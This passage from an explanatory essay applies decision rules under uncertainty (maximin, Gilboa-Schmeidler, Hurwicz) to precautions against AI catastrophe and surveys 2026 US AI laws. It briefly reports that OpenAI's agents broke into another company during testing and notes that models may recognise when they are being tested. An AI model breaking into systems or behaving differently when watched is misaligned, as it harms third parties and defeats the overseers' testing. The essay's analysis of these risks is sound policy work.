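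Ellsberg put his questions to economists and decision theorists at his seminars, so most of those who broke the axioms understood them. Some people, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them and would not change their minds, including, by Ellsberg's account, Savage himself. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found the same pattern of choices.

The experiment shows how people choose, but not necessarily how they should. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied by adding a coin toss. Suppose the player takes A on heads and D on tails. Since she prefers A to B and D to C, she should prefer this plan to taking B on heads and C on tails. Yet whatever colour she draws, both plans give her an even chance of $100. Ellsberg answered that the coin changed the problem. It does remove the unknown odds that the player disliked, but Raiffa's argument still shows that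 her preferences are hard to combine into a consistent plan.

### Three rules applied to one decision

Suppose a government can permit a new technology outright or take a precaution, such as a long period of testing. With permission, the technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −10,000 if it causes a disaster, in billions of dollars. The precaution gives up a tenth of the benefit and limits a disaster to a tenth of the damage, so it yields 90 or −1,000. If the probability of disaster is $p$, the expected values are

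$$\text{permit: } 100 - 10{,}100p \qquad\qquad \text{precaution: } 90 - 1{,}090p$$

They are equal when $p = 10/9{,}010$, or about 0.11%. Above that figure the precaution has the higher expected value.

Suppose the officials can say only that the probability lies between 0.01% and 5%. At 0.01%, permission has an expected value of 99.0 and the precaution 89.9. At 5%, permission has an expected value of −405 and the precaution 35.5. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* counts a choice as "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the range. Neither option meets this standard, so expected value alone doesn't determine which is better.

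*Maximin* resolves it by comparing only the worst outcomes. If $v(a,s)$ is the value of option $a$ when the world turns out to be in state $s$, the rule is to choose the option with the highest

$$\min_{s}\, v(a,s)$$

The worst outcome is −10,000 under permission and −1,000 under the precaution, so the precaution is the better choice under maximin. This would be true even if the chance of disaster were known to be one in a trillion, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes, not their probabilities.

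In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a version that does use probabilities. It applies to a person who has a set $C$ of probability distributions and can't choose among them. She works out the expected value of each option under every distribution in the set, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest:

$$\max_{a}\, \min_{P \in C}\, E_P[v(a)]$$

This rule can reproduce the choices in Ellsberg's experiment because the lowest possible chance of winning is higher with A (1/3) than with B (0), and higher with D (2/3) than with C (1/3). Plain maximin can't reproduce them because every bet might win nothing.

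In the policy example, both options get worse as the probability of disaster rises, so their expected values are lowest at 5%, the top of the range. These are −405 for permission and 35.5 for the precaution, so the rule favours the precaution. Using the rule here is the same as treating 5% as the true probability. If the top of the range were 0.1%, the expected values would be 89.9 for permission and 88.9 for the precaution, and the rule would favour permission. The officials who set the upper limit therefore largely make the decision, and a single pessimistic adviser could change the outcome.

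The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people should weigh the worst outcome against the best. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the worst outcome, the value of an option is

$$\alpha \times \text{worst} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best}$$

With equal weights, permission is worth −4,950 and the precaution −455. The precaution is better whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.11%, which matches the break-even probability because, with only two outcomes, $\alpha$ takes the same place in the formula as $p$. Choosing a weight of 1% therefore leads to the same decision here as believing that disaster has a 1% chance, although defenders of the rule say that $\alpha$ measures pessimism instead of belief.

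Hurwicz also applied his weights to the highest and lowest expected values over a range of probabilities. With the range from 0.01% to 5%, this rule favours the precaution if the pessimistic end gets more than about 2% of the weight. Ellsberg suggested mixing the lowest expected value with the one implied by a best estimate. If the officials' best estimate were 0.1%, which on its own favours permission, they would need to give that estimate about 99.8% of the weight to choose permission. When one option has a much worse outcome than the other, a little doubt about the probabilities is enough to determine the choice.

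### When the precaution could also end in disaster

The example has so far treated the precaution as fairly safe, but a precaution could also lead to a war or the lack of a vaccine, as in Manson's objection to bans. Suppose such a disaster would make the precaution worth −12,000, and that permission would have prevented it.

| | No disaster | Disaster from the technology | Disaster from the precaution |
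|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
| Precaution | 90 | −1,000 | −12,000 |

Maximin now favours permission, because the worst outcome under permission is −10,000, compared with −12,000 under the precaution. Hurwicz's rule also favours permission, whatever the weights, because its best outcome is better too. The precaution still makes a disaster from the technology much less damaging, but that no longer affects the choice under either rule.

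Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can still favour the precaution. Suppose the probability that the technology causes a disaster is between 0.01% and 5%, as before, and the probability that the precaution causes one is at most 1%.

| Rule | Permit | Precaution without its own disaster | Precaution with its own disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −10,000 | −1,000 | −12,000 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | −4,950 | −455 | −5,955 |
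| Gilboa and Schmeidler | −405 | 35.5 | −85.4 |

Under that last rule, the precaution remains the better choice unless its chance of ending in disaster could be above about 3.6%. The expected-value comparison also depends on this probability. If the precaution has a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster, it is worthwhile only if the technology has at least a 0.25% chance of doing so. If the precaution's chance is 1%, the technology's must be at least about 1.5%.

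Plain maximin is much more fragile, because thinking of a slightly worse scenario can reverse its decision. If the precaution's worst outcome were −9,999 instead of −12,000, the rule would favour the precaution again, even if that outcome were a hundred times as likely as a disaster from the technology.

### Gardiner's conditions

Few philosophers defend maximin as a rule for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

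The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to special circumstances, building on the work of John Rawls. In his example, one choice will either win you $100 or get you shot, and the other will win you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner's *core precautionary principle* (2006) recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

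- Nobody can know the probabilities, or estimates of them are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

An obvious objection is that the conditions make the rule trivial, since a society hardly needs a rule to justify removing a danger of catastrophe when it can do so while sacrificing almost nothing it values. The condition about gains matters most, and people dispute what it means. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it as saying that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to make up for them. On that reading, the condition can hold even when the gains are large. But then the smallest realistic chance of such an outcome would outweigh every benefit, which brings back the difficulties of Pascal's mugging.

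Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates for his principle. The crops now look like a poor choice, which suggests that people can misjudge whether the principle's conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single principle captures sensible caution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that these practices can't be ranked as weaker or stronger on a common scale.

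### Sunstein's and Farber's versions

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2005) wrote that regulators facing catastrophic risks of unknown probability might well do best to follow maximin. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gave three grounds for special precautions: people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected losses from a catastrophe are, politicians delay because precautions cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. Only the third ground depends on Knightian uncertainty, so much of his case would still hold if every probability were known.

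Sunstein sets further conditions for using maximin in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, where he mentions AI as a possible application. He warns of serious problems if removing the worst case would impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain dangers of its own. He would use maximin mainly when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. Officials can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without knowing any probabilities.

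He also points out that the argument can apply to best cases. If two options have similar worst cases, it makes sense to choose the one with a vastly better best case. Still, he concludes that strong protective measures against an unknown chance of real catastrophe are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

*Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) proposes an "α-precautionary principle" that uses Hurwicz's weighted average to consider the best outcome as well as the worst. Officials identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be, which determines the weight $\alpha$. Farber, a law professor, hopes this will leave value judgments to officials who answer to the public, instead of hiding them in technical analysis. A central office could also set a standard $\alpha$ for every agency.

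For climate change, Farber takes the worst case to be the collapse of the world economy, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and the best case to be a gain of $1 trillion. Even an optimist who puts only 1% of the weight on the worst case gets an expected loss, in trillions of dollars, of

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 - 0.99 \times 1 \approx 9$$

and should support a large investment in prevention. The figure depends almost entirely on the worst case. Farber's text equates $10^{16}$ dollars with $1,000 trillion, which is ten times too low. With $10^{16}$ dollars, the answer would be about $99 trillion.

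Farber recommends less precaution for nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles, than for climate change, because nanotechnology's risks are unknown but its potential benefits are extraordinary. He supports safety research and limits on public exposure, but probably not a halt to development. AI's best outcomes resemble those he expects of nanotechnology, while its worst are as bad as those he fears from climate change. His rule therefore gives no clear answer for AI until somebody chooses which best and worst outcomes to compare and how to weight them.

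### Objections to worst-case rules

Critics of maximin mainly object that it ignores everything except the worst case. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with less extreme dangers with probabilities as high as 90%. If it spends all it can on preventing the worst cases, it may have nothing left to address the harms that are very likely to happen.

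Economists made a related objection to Rawls, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities, but maximin is meant for cases where they don't. He concedes that the objection has force when people know the range the probability falls in. If the chance of disaster is certainly between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, it is hard to justify acting as though disaster were bound to happen.

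Others deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. The economist Milton Friedman thought that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. But many subjects in Ellsberg's experiment made choices that fit no consistent probabilities, which is direct evidence against Friedman's view. Sunstein adds that one could infer probabilities from his Labradors' behaviour, but this wouldn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the example of a political scientist asked for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, who could name a number, though nobody would think of acting on it.

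These replies show that an answer can be worthless as a guide, but they don't show that complete ignorance is common. Sunstein himself thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually at least set limits on a probability. That favours Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule over plain maximin. However, *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) notes that their rule can produce inconsistent decisions over time if people use one set of probabilities today and an unrelated set tomorrow. For example, a government might plan to permit an AI model if it passes a safety test, and then refuse once the model has passed. To avoid this, the government would have to decide in advance how each test result will change its range of probabilities.

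Worst-case reasoning need not depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown odds from *risk-avoidance*, which means giving worse outcomes extra attention even when their probabilities are known, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. If that is right, it matters less whether Knightian uncertainty exists, but defenders of precaution then have to explain how much extra attention the worst outcomes deserve, and why.

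All these rules also need a reasonably complete list of outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Lists may leave out whole kinds of harm. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses a distinction between *decisive* risks, which are abrupt disasters, and *accumulative* ones, in which damage builds up. It suggests that many people in the debate think too narrowly about how an existential threat could arise.

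One response is to add an unspecified outcome to the list, to stand for whatever nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) analyses a proposal of this kind, by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, that favours options not open to unfavourable surprises. The safer option is preferred if its advantage in the unspecified case, multiplied by the weight given to that case, exceeds what it gives up in the known ones. But the weight is again a matter of judgment, and a drastic precaution can also bring unfavourable surprises.

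Carpenter and colleagues propose a longer list of possible AI disasters. One team would keep writing detailed scenarios, and insurers working independently would estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues don't claim that their proposal would remove the uncertainty, but it would give officials a better basis for decisions than the worst scenario they happened to hear.

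### Whether AI meets the conditions

Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He favors adopting a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe over waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. In September 2024, he wrote in support of SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it two weeks later.

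His argument combines maximin with reasoning from probabilities, and the two don't fit together well. He relies on a survey in which experts gave extinction or something equally bad at least a 10% chance. If that estimate is good enough to act on, officials can use expected value and don't need maximin. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevented were likely to outweigh the harms. That is sensible, but it means the worst case alone can't determine whether to regulate.

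Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody knows how large it is. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. But the best-known legal statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Governments would still have to work out which measures are cost-effective.

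AI meets Gardiner's conditions only in part. Nobody has a reliable probability for a permanent worldwide dictatorship, but other AI dangers are easier to estimate. Righetti's range for the annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, but it still provides some information, which plain maximin would ignore. A global catastrophe is clearly unacceptable, and some of the routes to one are realistic enough to qualify.

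Whether people care little about the gains they would give up depends on the precaution. OpenAI would have given up almost nothing by running its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so the condition holds for measures like that. Expected value would usually support them too, but with maximin, people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the measure.

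A general halt to AI development does not meet the conditions for using maximin. The LEAP panel's forecasts imply that slower progress could mean more than a million additional deaths from infectious disease in a single year, which few people would call a minor loss. The worst case under a halt is also bad if less cautious governments ignore it. A halt might still be the right policy if the danger is probable enough, but its supporters would have to argue about how probable it is, and maximin was meant to avoid that argument.

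## Which precautions a small probability can justify

Most proposed precautions cost more than turning on an existing monitor and less than halting AI development. The break-even rule ranks them by how much each would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe to be worth its cost.

### Six measures, from cheap to costly

The table below applies the rule to a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, with each life valued at $1 million. The first three costs are round guesses at ten years of worldwide spending. The last three start from the LEAP panel's forecast that rapid AI progress could save 1.15 million lives from infectious disease in 2050. Delaying a gain of that size by three months would result in about 290,000 more deaths. A five-year halt would result in 5.75 million more deaths, and a five-year limit on capability that preserved half the gain would result in 2.9 million more.

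| Measure and assumed cost | Reduction needed (percentage points) | Share of a 0.01% risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and incident reporting ($10 billion) | 0.00125 | 12.5% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| Outside testing of new models ($20 billion) | 0.0025 | 25% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Disease surveillance ($100 billion) | 0.0125 | More than all | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| Three-month delay to releases (290,000 lives) | 0.036 | More than all | 3.6% | 0.7% |
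| Five-year limit on capability (2.9 million lives) | 0.36 | More than all | 36% | 7% |
| Five-year halt (5.75 million lives) | 0.72 | More than all | 72% | 14% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can justify research and perhaps testing, but preventing this catastrophe would not be enough to justify any delay, even one that eliminated the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, a halt is justified if it removes at least a seventh of the risk.

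The thresholds are rough. Counting cures for cancer and higher incomes among the lost benefits would raise the last three. Counting extinction instead of 800 million deaths would divide all six by ten. The order is more reliable than the numbers, because the threshold for a halt is nearly 600 times the threshold for research.

Some of the cheaper measures would be useful even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Faster incident reporting, for example, would have helped Australian officials after the Medicare breach. The case for disease surveillance is even stronger, and a government could accept it without believing anything about AI. Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19 occurs once every 59 years, which averages about 460,000 deaths a year. Spending $100 billion on surveillance over ten years would be worthwhile if it prevented one in 46 of the deaths expected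 in that time.

Outside testing is less certain to help. It reduces the risk only if somebody acts on a bad result, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

### What a delay has to achieve

Delaying AI development reduces risk only if it leads to better safeguards. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. If a company makes the same advances more slowly, it adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

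Gan, an economist, calculates what delaying AI development for safety research might cost. In the main scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed for 18 months has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for slowing development. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research for 7.5 months, its customers lose only 4.1% of the value of its services over five years. The loss is small because the company's computing power doubles every six months. After a one-year wait, for instance, it could carry out its original development programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for other uses.

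These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, customers lose 13% and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains. Someone who thinks the initial risk is 1% instead of 75% would also expect the plan to reduce the risk by far less.

The AI Futures Project's proposals include a cap on risk, for example 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. This cap is quite loose, since a company that stayed at it for two years would run a total risk of about 21%. It also requires assessors to measure the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do. Another proposal would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors could check computer use more easily than a probability, although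 a company might label ordinary product work as safety research.

### Must a precaution help even if the risk is negligible?

Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, opposes shutting AI down. He wrote in Scientific American that doing so makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal. He does support safety research, and thinks it is worthwhile even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because the same work reduces smaller and more certain harms. He would also reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance.

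Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar list using a stricter test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. This test rules out restricting AI development. A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepted the test but asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if forecasts are as unreliable as they say.

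Narayanan and Kapoor's test rejects any policy that would be a waste if the risk were negligible, so it can reject a safeguard that is well worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion, has no other use and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. If each life is valued at $1 million, the safeguard is worth $8 billion at a risk of 0.01%, slightly less than it costs, and $4 trillion at a risk of 5%. Rejecting it because the risk might be negligible is like refusing to buy a smoke alarm because the house might never catch fire. The opposite test accepts any policy that would be worthwhile if the risk were high. Used alone, it would approve a halt that caused millions of deaths whenever somebody could imagine a high enough risk. Policies that pass both tests are the obvious place to start, and for the rest somebody has to judge how likely the high-risk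 case is.

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, the legal researcher Phillips-Robins (2022) describes how US agencies could make that judgement. They would estimate costs and benefits in numbers, as they already do for major rules, and explain their reasoning in writing wherever the result depended on a tiny probability of a huge loss. They would not dismiss a risk merely because it fell below an arbitrary cut-off. Phillips-Robins considers the precautionary principle too vague for such cases and thinks agencies are too attached to cost-benefit analysis to give it up anyway. The written reasons would let Congress and outside experts see which guessed probability the decision depended on, though they wouldn't make the guess more accurate.

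Others, including Bengio, accept more burdensome limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for safety work.

### How much spending economists can justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) counts only people alive today and still arrives at very large sums. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, ten times the figure in the table above. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year.

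How much a country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones varied these assumptions in ten million simulations, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to limit COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%, though Jones says there is little sign that 4% was the right amount.

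In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending pays, approximately, only if

$$\xi \times T \times W > 1$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years before the danger arrives, and $W$ is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. In the central case, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, $W$ falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3. In Jones's model, it is then optimal to spend nothing, even to prevent human extinction.

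This result counts against the view that a small probability is enough to justify precautions, but it depends on the assumption that even the first dollar buys little safety. If some safeguards are cheap and effective, a government should pay for those even at a probability of 0.1%, and stop when the next safeguard costs too much.

Economists have also asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI's potential benefits. Jones (2025) summarises one set of answers in slides from a talk. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. If each doubling of income is worth as much to people as the last, they should accept a 33% chance of death. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because a rich person gains more from staying alive than from extra income.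 But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get far lower figures for cautious people, in a model where AI's benefit is faster growth in consumption. With growth of 30% a year, they find that society should build AI that can do all human work only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. This limit assumes that the parameter measuring how fast extra consumption loses its appeal is 1.5, which they consider realistic. At a value of 1 the limit is 45%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%, so a modest change in this parameter changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000. People can use such calculations to see what their view of risk commits them to, but a government can't rely on them to decide how much risk to accept.

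### When to act early and when to wait

All these calculations assume that governments decide only once. In practice, governments can act now, learn more and change course, unless the first step is irreversible. The value of keeping a choice open is called *option value*.

Suppose a new AI system is worth $100 billion if it is safe and causes $10 trillion in damage if it is not, and there is a 0.5% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it today has an expected value, in billions, of

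$$0.995 \times 100 - 0.005 \times 10{,}000 = 49.5$$

Waiting a year gives up $10 billion of the benefit. If tests during that year would reveal any danger with probability $d$, and the company would then cancel the release, the expected value of waiting is

$$0.995 \times 90 - 0.005 \times (1-d) \times 10{,}000 = 39.55 + 50d$$

Waiting is worth about $10 billion less than releasing the system now if the tests cannot detect any danger, and $40 billion more if they are certain to detect any danger that exists. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the tests would catch at least one danger in five.

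Now suppose the damage is reversible, so the company could withdraw an unsafe system after it had done $200 billion in harm. Immediate release is then worth $98.5 billion, while waiting is worth less than $90 billion even with perfect tests, so it is better to release the system and withdraw it if it proves unsafe. The option to wait is valuable when the harm would be permanent and people would learn something from the delay.

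People also learn from using a technology. OpenAI learned by running its agents that they would break into another company. A halt in the spring of 2026 would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI would not have learned this from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, build a model with both kinds of learning, in which nobody can undo a technology once it has spread. They prove that a regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by limiting how much a company may expand the technology in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Among policies with that guarantee, this is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that the regulator knows enough to set the limit, so it supports gradual release more clearly than any particular speed.

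In AI policy, "wait for more evidence" can mean taking a precaution, such as delaying a release, or putting one off, such as delaying a law. In climate research, it usually means putting the precaution off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting to cut emissions can be best when scientists are learning fast and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is best when learning is slow and the climate could reach a tipping point soon. An expensive AI law that would be hard to repeal is worth postponing for the same reason as a dangerous release, if evidence is coming soon and little can go wrong in the meantime. In 2026, AI capabilities were improving fast enough to make the second condition doubtful.

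Companies have little reason to protect this option for everyone else. Uncertainty normally makes firms postpone investments they can't reverse, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a danger shared by all competitors doesn't stop a race that has already begun. A company that waits still faces the risk its rivals create and also loses the prize. Preserving the option therefore usually takes a law or an agreement.

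### What governments have done without an agreed probability

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk, although forecasters still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. None of these laws required a finding of a particular probability, and the duties they impose are among the least burdensome in the ranking.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's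 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal measure over three rounds in early 2025. They thought rewards for finding and disclosing risks and voluntary safety standards were the most promising. They put mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions among the least promising, and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. They rated audits low on both desirability and feasibility, so the Illinois law shows only that they were wrong about what a legislature might pass.

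The federal government has taken precautions further up the ranking, with less explanation. An executive order in June 2026 called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

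The withdrawal lasted 19 days. It surely did not set back all AI progress by that long, but even if it had, removing a one-in-13,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people would have been enough to offset the delay. That is a modest requirement, but outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal met it. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements.

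Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would be the only measure here near the costly end of the ranking. Most of the act's provisions would take 18 months to start.

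Requiring approval lets a regulator stop a release without committing in advance to do so. This is much less disruptive than a halt if the regulator approves safe models quickly, but nearly as disruptive if it doesn't.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Precautions also take attention away from other problems. In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that other dangers from AI were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a person using AI could do whatever a rogue system might do, and much sooner. They also suspected that rules against future rogue systems would entrench the companies asking for them. They still supported precautions against risks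 that had not yet materialised, through institutions that could also deal with present harms, so they disagreed with the signatories mostly about priorities.

The claim that one subject crowds out the other is partly about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and questions several of them. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

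Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read nothing or to read five news items about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

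People who read about catastrophe became more likely to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained the greater concern in every group. In the second experiment, the catastrophe items lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, which points towards distraction. But that drop fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

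This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that catastrophe uses it up. It is much weaker evidence about the critics' main concern, which is what governments and funders do. Reading five headlines once is very different from seeing years of news coverage, and although a person can worry about two problems without worrying less about either, a regulator with twenty inspectors can't send them all to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise remain open. Having the same people work on both kinds of risk, as Price suggests, would avoid some duplication, but they would still have to choose what to do first.

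Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners' warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raised concern more.
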